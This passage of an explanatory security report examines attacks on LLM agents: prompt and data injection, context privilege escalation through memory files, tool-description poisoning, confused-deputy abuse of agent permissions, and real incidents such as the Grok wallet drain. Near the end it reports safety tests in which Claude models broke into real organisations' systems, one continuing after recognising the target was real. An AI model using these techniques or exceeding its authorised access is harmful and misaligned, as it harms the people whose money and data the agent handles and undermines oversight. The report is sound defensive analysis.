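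Agents also leave recognisable patterns in encrypted traffic. In its review of earlier work, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that one method scored 0.866 out of 1 at identifying which agent had produced a stretch of traffic.

OpenAI and xAI addressed the Whisper Leak problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of an answer. On one model hosted by Microsoft, the padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, and McDonald and Bar Or think current attack methods probably no longer pose a practical risk at that level. Sending several tokens at once or adding dummy packets also helped, but neither removed the leak. Random padding disguises sizes but leaves timing visible, and *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis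 Attacks* (2026) concludes that an effective defence has to reshape the whole traffic pattern.

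## What can an attacker gain by writing to the context window?

The customer with the coffee grinder got one refund by writing to the context window. He could gain more if the harness mislabeled his text, the model mistook it for a system record, or the assistant saved it to memory.

### Message roles as a ranking of trust

Companies that train language models try to limit the damage by labelling each piece of text in the context window with a message role and training the model to give some roles priority over others. OpenAI uses five roles, from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool. Anthropic and Google use slightly different sets with a similar order. The ranking matters when two instructions conflict, or when low-ranked text contains a risky request. In the support assistant, the refund policy would have the system or developer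 role, and the shop's task would have the user role. A customer's e-mail would have the tool role because a tool fetched it from the mailbox.

The model learned this ranking in training, so the ranking makes some outputs less likely but doesn't rule any out. The ranking also depends on the harness to label each message correctly. Suppose the programmer who built the assistant made the harness pass each customer's e-mail to the model in the user role. The model would then treat the false note about the grinder as if the shop had written it. Training the model to follow the ranking more reliably wouldn't help, because it would still be following the wrong label.

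### Text that gains rank or outlives its session

*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) reports how 12 widely used harnesses assign these labels. Most run programming agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Besides the conversation, the harnesses load saved memories, instruction files in the project folder, settings, and descriptions of "skills", which are short guides to particular jobs. Some also load file names or the project's recent change history. Much of this happens automatically, and the vendors often don't document it.

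Li and colleagues describe each source of text as *S* = (*s*, *ρ*, *σ*). Here *s* is the content, *ρ* is the role in which it enters the context window, and *σ* is its scope. A source with session scope affects one run of the agent, one with project scope affects every run in that project, and one with user scope affects everything the user does with the agent. An attack copies content from a source *j*, which the attacker controls, to a source *k* with more privilege. The paper calls this context privilege escalation and divides it into two classes:

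- In message-role escalation, the text rises to a more trusted role, so *ρ<sub>j</sub>* < *ρ<sub>k</sub>*.
- In cross-scope escalation, the text outlives its session or spreads to other projects, so *σ<sub>j</sub>* < *σ<sub>k</sub>*.

An attacker can gain both persistence and a more trusted role by getting an agent to copy text into a memory file. When an agent reads a web page, the text normally enters the context window in the tool role and disappears when the session ends. But if the page leads the agent to save a sentence in the project's memory file, the harness will load that sentence at the next start, even if the page is gone. In some products, the sentence will then have the system role.

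The study lists 16 attack vectors of three types. Seven exploit the variety of sources, since an outsider may be able to add to a file or folder that the harness loads automatically. Two exploit the plain-text tags that harnesses use to mark where one source ends and the next begins, because an attacker can type the same tags. The other seven exploit the rules for assembling the context, such as the rule that decides which of two files takes precedence.

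To count the exposed sources, Li and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to read a harness's code and list every source the harness loads. The tool found 463 sources and excluded 161, mostly because nobody could put arbitrary text in them. It placed a random string in each of the others, ran the harness, and checked whether the string appeared in the request to the model, and in which role. This confirmed 282 sources, of which 183 entered in the system role and only 30 in the tool role. The harnesses also assigned different roles to similar material. Codex and Claude Code gave a project's instruction files the user role, while six others, including OpenClaw, gave them the system role.

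This step shows only that text placed in the 282 sources reaches the model, although the paper describes all of them as vulnerable. A second test checked whether text could move from a less trusted source into a more trusted one. For each of 1,761 pairs of sources, the tool put an instruction in the less trusted source, ran the agent, deleted the original instruction and started the agent again on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, a copy of the instruction was present in the second run for 1,315 pairs, and the agent obeyed it for 1,034.

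Those instructions were harmless, such as adding a tag to a reply, and a model might refuse a dangerous one more often. But the tool used a simple template, and a skilled attacker could probably do better. Some of the 1,761 pairs are also harder to reach than others, since the less trusted source may be a project file that few outsiders can edit.

In one demonstration, Codex reviewed proposed changes to a web server and could approve and merge them. The attacker's proposal contained a serious security flaw and a file that, under Codex's precedence rules, replaced the maintainers' instructions. Codex approved the proposal. When the researchers submitted the same code without the extra file, Codex reported the flaw. In another demonstration, Gemini CLI ran inside a sandbox, which is meant to keep an agent from changing anything outside its project folder. Its memory tool could still write outside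 the sandbox, so an instruction hidden in one project became part of the user's memory for all projects and remained there after the original project was deleted.

The researchers reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions that mitigate the attacks. Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a list of every source their harness loads, with its role and scope, so that engineers can at least see which files need protecting. Without this list, even a careful user may check the obvious instruction files and miss one in a deep subfolder, as the user in the Gemini scenario does.

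### Forged facts in a correctly labelled message

Even when messages are labeled correctly, the model must still judge which facts inside them to believe. An e-mail tool returns each e-mail as a record in which the mail service fills in the sender's address and the sender writes the body. The whole record reaches the model with the tool role, although the address is much better evidence than the body. The grinder customer could write a body that looks, in part, like a second record from the returns desk. The model may then mistake the one e-mail for two, which ordinary software would not do.

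This is agent data injection, which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, introduced in July 2026. They compare it with the more familiar attack by asking where the model behaves as if the attacker's text had been. Let *M* be the model, *I* its instructions, *T* the data it can trust, *U* the data that outsiders control and *A* the attacker's addition to *U*. When an attacker injects an instruction, the model responds as if *A* were part of *I*:

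*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

When he injects data, it responds as if *A* were part of *T*:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

In the second case, the agent keeps working on the user's task but uses false information. The researchers demonstrated three versions of this attack against commercial and open-source products.

| Forged fact | What the agent did | Products affected |
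|---|---|---|
| The identity of a button on a web page | Tried to open more product reviews and clicked "Buy Now" | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| The author of a comment | Ran a stranger's command, believing that a project maintainer had recommended it | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
| The result of an earlier tool call | Merged code that it had never examined | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

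Asking the user for approval didn't prevent these attacks. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't say which button it meant. The programming agents explained why they wanted to run a command, but the explanation repeated the model's mistake.

The attack resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker also inserts the punctuation that separates one field from another. A database responds only to exactly the right punctuation, so programmers can neutralise the few characters that matter. Language models are less strict about punctuation. In tests with JSON, a common text format for records, GPT-5.2 accepted forged records in at least 35.8 per cent of cases even when the punctuation was wrong enough for ordinary software to reject them. Removing every suspicious character stopped nearly all the JSON attacks, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths. The six models then answered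 only 68 to 72 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, down from 81 to 85 per cent.

Without that protection, the attack succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of the JSON tests, depending on the model. For web pages, the success rate ranged from 33.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 per cent for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Because these tests only required the model to answer questions about the data, Choi and colleagues also tested an agent running GPT-5.2 in simulated workplaces, with e-mail, banking and travel bookings. Injected instructions succeeded in 0.2 per cent of 935 attempts, compared with 49.1 per cent of 108 attempts for injected data.

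That gap suggests that training against hidden instructions had worked, but only against hidden instructions. A model that ignores instructions in its data can still act on false data. Filters have the same weakness. One widely available filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 326 of the 935 injected instructions but none of the 108 data attacks, which contain no commands and look like ordinary records. Another type of check tests whether the agent's next action fits the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 data attacks through, because the user had requested that code be merged after an apparently successful review. It sent the other 14 to a person for review, but gave the right reason for only one.

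Random identifiers helped more. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser labels each button with an unpredictable code, so the researchers couldn't forge a button's identity. In the simulated workplaces, adding random codes to field names cut the attacks' success rate to 28.7 per cent. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction, and the agent included it in a total without checking its code. Only strict provenance tracking, which follows each piece of data back to its origin, stopped all 108 attacks, but with it the agent could finish far fewer ordinary tasks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged Choi and colleagues' reports, while Nanobrowser's developers had not replied.

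An attacker may not need to forge a record. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) studies what it calls task tampering, in which a legitimate participant, such as a seller or supplier, distorts a decision the agent was going to make anyway. This participant can write only where his role normally allows and doesn't know exactly what the user has requested, but he can foresee which decisions will depend on his text. The grinder customer, for example, writes only his own e-mail, but he knows the assistant will read it when deciding on his refund.

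### One entry that affects many sessions

Each of these attacks could end with the ticket that contained it, but a false note saved in the support assistant's memory file can affect tickets unrelated to the grinder. Suppose the customer gets the assistant to record that the returns desk now confirms returns through the customer's own e-mail. The next person to claim a return would benefit from the note without knowing it exists.

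*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) follows planted memories through three stages: the assistant has to save the false memory, the system has to retrieve it in a later conversation, and the model has to act on it. The attacker controlled only a document or web page that the user asked the assistant to read, and couldn't see the memory or take part in the later conversation. One of the paper's examples is a false preference for sending exported files to a particular outside address, which has no effect until the user next exports a file, and that may be weeks later.

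The researchers tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8 per cent of cases, and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions. In systems where separate software manages the memory, all three stages succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of the tests on later conversations. For later agent tasks related to the false memory, the figure reached 66 per cent.

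A reported success rate may cover only one stage of an attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), for example, measures later influence only for entries that the agent has already saved. If an attack saves its entry in 10 per cent of attempts, and saved entries influence the agent 90 per cent of the time, the attack would score 90 per cent on that measure, although only 9 per cent of attempts succeed.

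The design of the memory system also makes a large difference. *MemoryDojo* (2026) measured how often five memory systems retrieved planted text in later tasks. A-MEM and Memora retrieved it in more than 80 per cent of tasks, while Graphiti did so in 33.43 per cent. Mem0 saved the planted text in only 60.75 per cent of attempts, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and loses some details.

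There is some evidence that a well-filled memory is harder to poison. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini accepted every planted entry when its memory was empty, but only 25 per cent when the memory already contained correct and relevant entries. A Llama model accepted planted entries but never acted on them once it had enough good examples to follow. Both are older models, however, and *MemoryDojo* found a weaker effect: planting the text halfway through a series of sessions, when the memory had already filled up, generally reduced its influence but didn't eliminate it. A new deployment is therefore probably the easiest target, but an established one still needs protection.

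A false entry can reach other people if they share the memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested later sessions of the same user, so their figures don't measure harm to others. The support assistant has one memory file for all customers. At 500 messages a day, a note that the harness retrieved for a third of them would enter the context window about 167 times. Loading only notes about the verified sender, which the shop should do anyway for privacy, would keep one customer's planted note out of other customers' tickets. It wouldn't help with a note about general policy, because the harness has to load those for everyone. The safest option is to prevent the assistant from writing policy notes.

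### Injections on the public web

Researchers designed all the attacks described so far. Criminals and pranksters also plant text for language models to read, and this text is easiest to count on the public web.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses that the public archive Common Crawl had collected in October 2025. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Website operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the injections, and users had placed only 1.8 per cent, for example in comments.

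Few of these texts were attempts at theft. The researchers added results from two other search services and sorted the resulting 15,387 injections by purpose. The largest group, 8,469 injections, told the model to produce nonsense, such as random numbers. The next largest group, 4,093, tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors. A product, a website or a person was promoted in 1,521, including 48 that promoted job candidates. Only 13 tried to extract a system prompt or other secrets.

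Most of these instructions would also have failed. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest rate at which models followed them was 8 per cent, among smaller models reading pages as plain text. When the models could see the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl on its security blog in April 2026. Its researchers searched for common phrases, had the company's Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away. They also found a small number of malicious texts meant to steal data or delete the reader's files. Many of these looked like experiments by individual website authors, and the researchers found little sign of the advanced methods that security specialists had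 published in 2025.

The malicious group grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be only a few pages. Its researchers still expect attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents can now do more for an attacker who controls them and attackers are automating their work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of real injections in the same week. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes other cases.

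Both searches of Common Crawl count planted texts rather than victims, and both start from familiar phrases. They would miss a forged record or a false statement in ordinary business language, the attacks that current models resist least well. They also exclude private mailboxes and shared documents, and Google notes that the archive omits most social media. Eight pages in a million is a reasonable estimate of how often a browsing agent would meet a crude injection on a random page, but it is a poor guide to what the support assistant will meet, because anyone can e-mail the assistant directly.

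## How can an agent's permissions be abused without being stolen?

A planted instruction can do no more harm than the agent's accounts allow. If the support assistant had only been able to read orders and write replies, the customer with the coffee grinder might have persuaded it to write a friendly e-mail, but not to pay $180. He didn't need the password to its account, because the assistant used its own access to make the payment. Engineers encountered this kind of abuse decades before language models existed.

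### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an event about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and kept it in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a statistics file in SYSX. To let it write to that file, Tymshare's engineers gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.

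SYSX also contained Tymshare's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's license and allowed it. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse all of SYSX either, since someone with proper access might want output there. Banning the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the license, for an unrelated purpose.

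He explains that the compiler "serves two masters". The customer gave it authority for the debugging output, and Tymshare gave it authority for the statistics. The compiler had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply.

Specialists in access control call this arrangement ambient authority. A program has ambient authority if it can perform any permitted action just by naming the object and the operation. The system checks which program made the request but not the purpose, so the program can use a right granted for one job in any other job. Most computers still work this way. A program you start can normally open any file you can.

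Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to declare whose authority it was using. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. Hardy preferred the capability token (he calls it a "capability"), an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a token for his output file instead of a name. The customer had no token for the billing file, so he couldn't have made the compiler write to it.

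### From the compiler to the agent

The grinder refund has nearly the same parts.

| Tymshare | The support assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and its harness |
| The customer who ran the compiler | The customer who sent the e-mail |
| The name of the billing file | The false note about a returned grinder |
| The home files license | The permission to issue refunds |
| The operating system's check of the license | The harness's check that the order is real and the amount is below $200 |
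| The lost billing records | The $180 |

A personal agent's permissions can be abused this way too. An assistant that manages someone's mailbox logs in as that person and has all of their rights there. A stranger can't open the mailbox but can send a message to it, and the agent that reads the message has the rights the stranger lacks.

Unlike a model, the compiler followed fixed code. The same file name always produced the same result, and a patient engineer could have examined every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A model interprets what it reads, so two customers can send the same false note in different words and get different answers. Zhu and Wang point out that the caller in older systems was usually predictable software from the application's own developer, while an agent's requests depend on conversations, documents and tool results, and may contain details that the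 user never inspected.

Hardy's tokens would have worked at Tymshare because programmers could write code that used the customer's token for debugging output and Tymshare's for statistics. The solution is weaker when a model has both tokens and decides which one to use, because planted text can influence the decision. Ordinary software therefore has to match each token to its purpose before the model chooses.

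The refund also differs from the billing file in what has to be checked. At Tymshare, checking the customer's own authority would have ruled out the write. But no customer of the shop has authority to refund himself, and one who returned his grinder has the same rights as one who kept it, so the refund tool has to check the returns desk's records. Looking up an order is closer to Hardy's case, since the harness can use the verified sender's rights.

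### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

An attacker who steals an agent's credential can use it without going through the agent. Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. It connected to the businesses' other systems, such as their Salesforce customer records, through OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act inside another without the account's password.

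Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google, dates the main thefts to between 8 and 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of Salesforce records and searched them for passwords and for keys to other services. They also used Drift tokens to read e-mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

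The internet company Cloudflare (2025) described its own losses in detail. It had used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The chat integration also had permission to export support cases in bulk, and on 17 August the attackers used the stolen credential to copy the text of those cases in just over three minutes. Some customers had pasted secrets into their messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it saw no suspicious use of any.

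Nobody misled Drift's model, so better training against planted instructions would not have helped. Cancelling the tokens, which Salesloft and Salesforce did on 20 August, did help. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026) describes the same pattern in later breaches at Vercel and Composio.

### A wallet that paid out on request

When an attacker tricks an agent into using its own credential, there is no stolen token to cancel. In May 2026, an attacker took about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, without obtaining the wallet's private key. Bankr, a service whose agent carries out cryptocurrency transactions, had set up the wallet automatically. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet and Grok's X account controlled it entirely.

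According to BeInCrypto, an attacker expanded a Grok-linked crypto wallet's right to make transfers by giving it a non-fungible token, a unique digital item. The token unlocked the transfer tools of Bankr's agent. He then sent a message in Morse code on X that led Grok and the agent to transfer 3 billion units of a currency called DRB. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, values them at $150,000 to $200,000.

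CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* treats the case as a failure of controls and notes that a transfer is final once the wallet has signed and broadcast it. Recovery then depends on the other party, public pressure or the police. Bankr said about 80 per cent of the money came back and the rest was in dispute.

A misled agent can also give away a credential that works elsewhere. The developers of Cline, a programming agent, used another agent to sort bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. That agent could run commands and edit files, and any GitHub user could start it by filing a report, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that a user could give it instructions in a report's title.

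On 17 February 2026, someone who had obtained Cline's publishing token released an altered version of the program. For about eight hours, updating Cline also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads and its claim that the attacker got the token through a planted issue title. The evidence for that claim is weaker than the headline suggests. Khan had confirmed the weakness only on a copy of Cline's project, and one report listed in the AI Incident Database still calls the attack method "suspected". If the blog is right, Cline's developers had to cancel the token and also stop an agent that any stranger could address from running commands.

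### One account with power over everyone's

Many agents serve thousands of people through a single account with rights over all of them. Meta built such a tool, High Touch Support, to help people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. It could start a password reset on the account a person named.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the company discovered on 31 May that outsiders had exploited the system. They had asked for resets on other people's accounts and supplied their own e-mail addresses, and the system never checked whether the address belonged to the account. The Decoder reports that the campaign lasted nearly seven weeks. Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* gives the number of people affected as 20,225. The hijackers could read victims' direct messages, contact details and dates of birth,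 according to This Week in Security. The first public account, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, connected the method with takeovers of prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

The AI's role is less clear. The hackers said they had simply asked the chatbot to change the e-mail address on the target's account. Devitt (2026), in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*, quotes Meta's statement that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code meant the addresses were not compared. Both versions can be true if the chatbot passed on the request and the software behind it failed to check.

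This is the recent incident closest to Tymshare's. An attacker named an account that wasn't his, and the tool used its own authority to act on it. Meta's defence resembles Hardy's remark that the debugging code had been correct. A more cautious chatbot might have asked some of the attackers more questions, but only a check outside the model could reliably tell one customer's account from another's, and that check didn't run.

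The shop's assistant has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because its account can refund any order in the database. Unless the harness ties each refund to the verified sender of the e-mail, one customer's message can trigger a refund on another customer's order.

### What the support assistant could lose in a day

The shop can work out the most it could lose without knowing anything about the model. At 500 tickets a day and up to $200 a ticket, that is $100,000 a day, even if no data leaks.

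This assumes that every ticket goes wrong, which is unlikely. If false notes filled the queue and the model acted on 2 per cent of them, the shop would lose about $2,000. But the 2 per cent applies only to the wording attackers have used so far, and it could rise because an attacker who finds a sentence that works will send it again. The limit applies however persuasive the attacker becomes.

If the refund tool lets the assistant choose both the amount and the account to pay, the shop can restrict each choice.

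| Rule in the harness | Most the shop pays out in a day | Who can profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $200 on any real order, to any account | 500 × $200 = $100,000 | Anyone who can name a real order |
| No more than the order's price, which averages $30 | 500 × $30 = $15,000 | Anyone who can name a real order |
| The same, and only to the card that paid | 500 × $30 = $15,000 | Only the people who placed the orders |

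The cap on the amount cuts the exposure by 85 per cent, but only if the harness subtracts earlier refunds on the same order. Otherwise, an attacker could claim the same $30 every day. The $15,000 figure also assumes ordinary orders. An attacker who can choose the orders will choose expensive ones, and the grinder refund would still go through at $180. A flat limit of $30 per refund would make $15,000 the true maximum, but a person would then have to handle every larger refund.

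Sending refunds only to the original card leaves the total unchanged but removes most of the reason to attack. A stranger who claims refunds on other people's orders now sends the money to those people. To collect $15,000 himself, he would first have to spend $15,000 at the shop, and his profit would be the goods he kept. The grinder customer can still cheat, but only on things he has bought. The restriction doesn't deter someone who wants to hurt the shop rather than enrich himself, and after such an attack the shop would have to ask several hundred customers to return the money.

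Honest customers lose nothing under either rule unless their card has expired. The assistant never needed permission to refund more than the price or to choose where the money goes.

### Rights granted and rights used

Excessive permission can be measured similarly. Let *G* be the set of rights an account has and *U* the set its work requires. The excess is the set of rights in *G* but not in *U*. As a share of *G*, it is 1 − |*U*|/|*G*|.

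*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) measured this gap in 789 *serverless* applications, which are collections of small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. These applications aren't agents, but they depend on similar permission settings. Developers had granted the average application 683.37 permissions, while its programs' interactions required 2.40. The median application had 9 and needed 1.

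The median better reflects ordinary practice, because a few very broad grants inflate the average. Developers often write a wildcard, a single entry that covers every operation of a service, and the researchers counted each operation it allowed. Another cause of excess permissions was granting rights to a whole application at once. The researchers could have removed about 74 per cent of the permissions in the 699 applications that did only this, compared with 41 per cent in the 52 that set rights for each program separately.

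Figures for agents are less complete. *SkillScope* (2026) examined publicly available agent skills for actions beyond what the user's task called for. One common pattern was over-collection, in which a skill gathers or sends out more information than the task needs. The problem was concentrated in general-purpose tools, which made up 2,211 of the affected skills, or about a third, and productivity tools, which made up another 1,608. These figures don't show what proportion of all skills is affected.

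*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that found substantial over-privilege in three domains. It also warns against treating every powerful permission as excessive. Legitimate tasks may require an agent to write files, run programs or contact outside services.

*MCP-38* (2026) classifies threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It describes two ways that agents tend to accumulate permissions. When an agent loads several tools at once, an attacker who manipulates it gains the combined permissions of all of them, so limits on combining permissions matter as well as limits on each tool. Permissions also build up over time, because new features add permissions that nobody withdraws when the features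 are removed.

A count of unused rights also misses the mismatch that concerns Zhu and Wang, between what an account may do and what the current request justifies. They state their remedy as a condition on the permissions for a session:

*P*<sub>session</sub>(*u*) ⪯ *P*<sub>static</sub>(*a*)

Here *u* is the user's request, *a* is the connected application, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The request may narrow the application's standing permissions but never widen them. The support assistant uses its refund permission every day, so a monthly audit would find nothing wrong. But the assistant doesn't need that permission to handle a ticket that asks when a parcel will arrive.

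Removing unused permissions helps most when the attacker wants something the agent never needed, such as bulk export from a chat tool or the ability to run commands through a program that sorts bug reports. It does little to prevent improper refunds from an assistant whose job includes issuing them.

### Misuse without an attacker

An agent's permissions can lead to harm even when no outsider is trying to exploit them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during safety tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and they involved six of those runs.

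In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models were therefore misled by a false statement in Anthropic's own prompt, not by text that an outsider had planted.

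In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It continued even after it had identified the company as real in its written reasoning. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model also broke into a company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

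Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to act as intended. The company has an obvious interest in that explanation, and it said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its account partly supports both explanations, because the three models had the same unintended access but behaved differently once they saw the evidence.

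The machines had internet access that the tests did not require. The prompt included a statement that there was no internet access, but only a network setting could have removed the access. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

A milder version could happen at the shop on any working day. Suppose a delivery van breaks down and an employee tells the assistant to refund the lost parcels, but the assistant also refunds the late ones. Nobody has deceived it, and every refund is within its permissions. The cap on each refund still limits the loss, and the shop knows which customers to ask for the money back because it went to the original cards.

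## Who decides which tool is called, and how can that decision be taken over?

The limits on the support assistant's account cap how much it can pay out, but they don't determine which payments it makes. Suppose a customer returns a $60 kettle and the returns desk confirms it. The shop hasn't yet tied refunds to the original card, so the refund tool accepts any destination account. If a stranger's text leads the model to enter his account number instead of the customer's, he receives the $60. The stranger changed only the recipient of a refund that the shop owed and the assistant had permission to issue.

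Choosing which tool to call is part of tool authority, the power to decide which permitted tool call the harness carries out and with what arguments. In most agents, the model has this power. Zhu and Wang point out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes tools as controlled by the model, so a model may find and call them without anyone's approval. An outsider can take over the choice through a tool's description or through the arguments the model fills in. An outsider can also bypass the model at the dispatch step, where the harness executes the call.

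### The fields of a tool call

A tool call is like a short form with several fields. Software can easily check that the form is complete and that an amount is a number, but these checks don't show who chose the values. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where a value that should only count as evidence ends up selecting or approving an action. In his example, an agent may use the log of an automated software build to identify the file that failed, but it shouldn't use the log to choose a database administration tool or mark a change as approved.

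Applied to the support assistant, his approach gives roughly the following division.

| Field | In a refund call | What a customer's e-mail may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The refund tool | A request, which the shop's policy allows or refuses |
| Operation | Pay now, or draft a refund for review | Nothing |
| Target | Order 4417 | The order number, if the order belongs to the verified sender |
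| Recipient | The card that paid | Nothing |
| Approval state | Return confirmed by the returns desk | Nothing, even if the e-mail contains the word "approved" |
| Note to staff | The customer's complaint | The whole text |

Santos-Grueiro looks at what influenced a field as well as where its text came from. The name of the refund tool comes from the shop's own list, but if a planted sentence made the model pick it, the choice came from outside. Applied strictly, this would rule out every refund, because each one starts with a customer's e-mail. He therefore lets trusted software check a value from outside text and release it for one field only. After such a check, a file path from the build log may fill the path field, but it can't also select the tool. Likewise, a customer's e-mail may start a refund request but can't also supply its approval.

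Authorization must also cover whether the call happens and how often. A customer who writes twice about one return shouldn't receive two refunds, even if every field in both calls is correct.

The note to staff looks harmless because the refund tool doesn't act on it. But if the shop adds a second agent that reads staff notes and can issue refunds, the complaint is outside text for that agent and needs the same treatment as the original e-mail. Commands and database queries cause a similar problem because they look like ordinary text in a field until a program runs them.

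### Descriptions that advertise a tool

A model can choose a tool only if the tool is made available to it. Under MCP, the harness connects to one or more servers, which may belong to different suppliers, and requests a list of tools from each. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an explanation of its arguments, and the harness copies it into the context window. MCP doesn't limit the length of a description or restrict its content, so a supplier can use it to give the model instructions as easily as to explain the tool.

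Skill files reach the model in two stages. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the name and description of every installed skill enter the system prompt before the user asks for anything. The body is loaded only when the agent decides that the skill is relevant. Nothing ensures that the description matches the body, so a skill can be described as doing one thing and contain instructions to do another.

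An attacker can get a malicious tool called by giving it a misleading description. In *MCPXKIT* (2025), a malicious tool's description stated that the usual method was out of date and directed the model to use the malicious tool instead. The agent switched in more than 80 per cent of runs. It had little information besides the description, because a model normally can't inspect a tool's code.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes the largest controlled experiment of 2026. It tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models with 12 frameworks, the software kits developers use to build a harness, for 9,720 combinations. OpenAI's plain programming interface counted as one of the 12 frameworks. Each agent had access to a legitimate server and a malicious one. The tools really ran, and a separate server recorded any secrets sent to it.

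The attacks succeeded in 2,113 combinations, or 22.9 per cent of those counted, but the successes varied in severity. In 64.9 per cent of them, the evidence was that the harness had sent the tool call the attacker wanted. In another 23.0 per cent, the agent also contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1 per cent, or about 256 cases, a secret verifiably arrived there.

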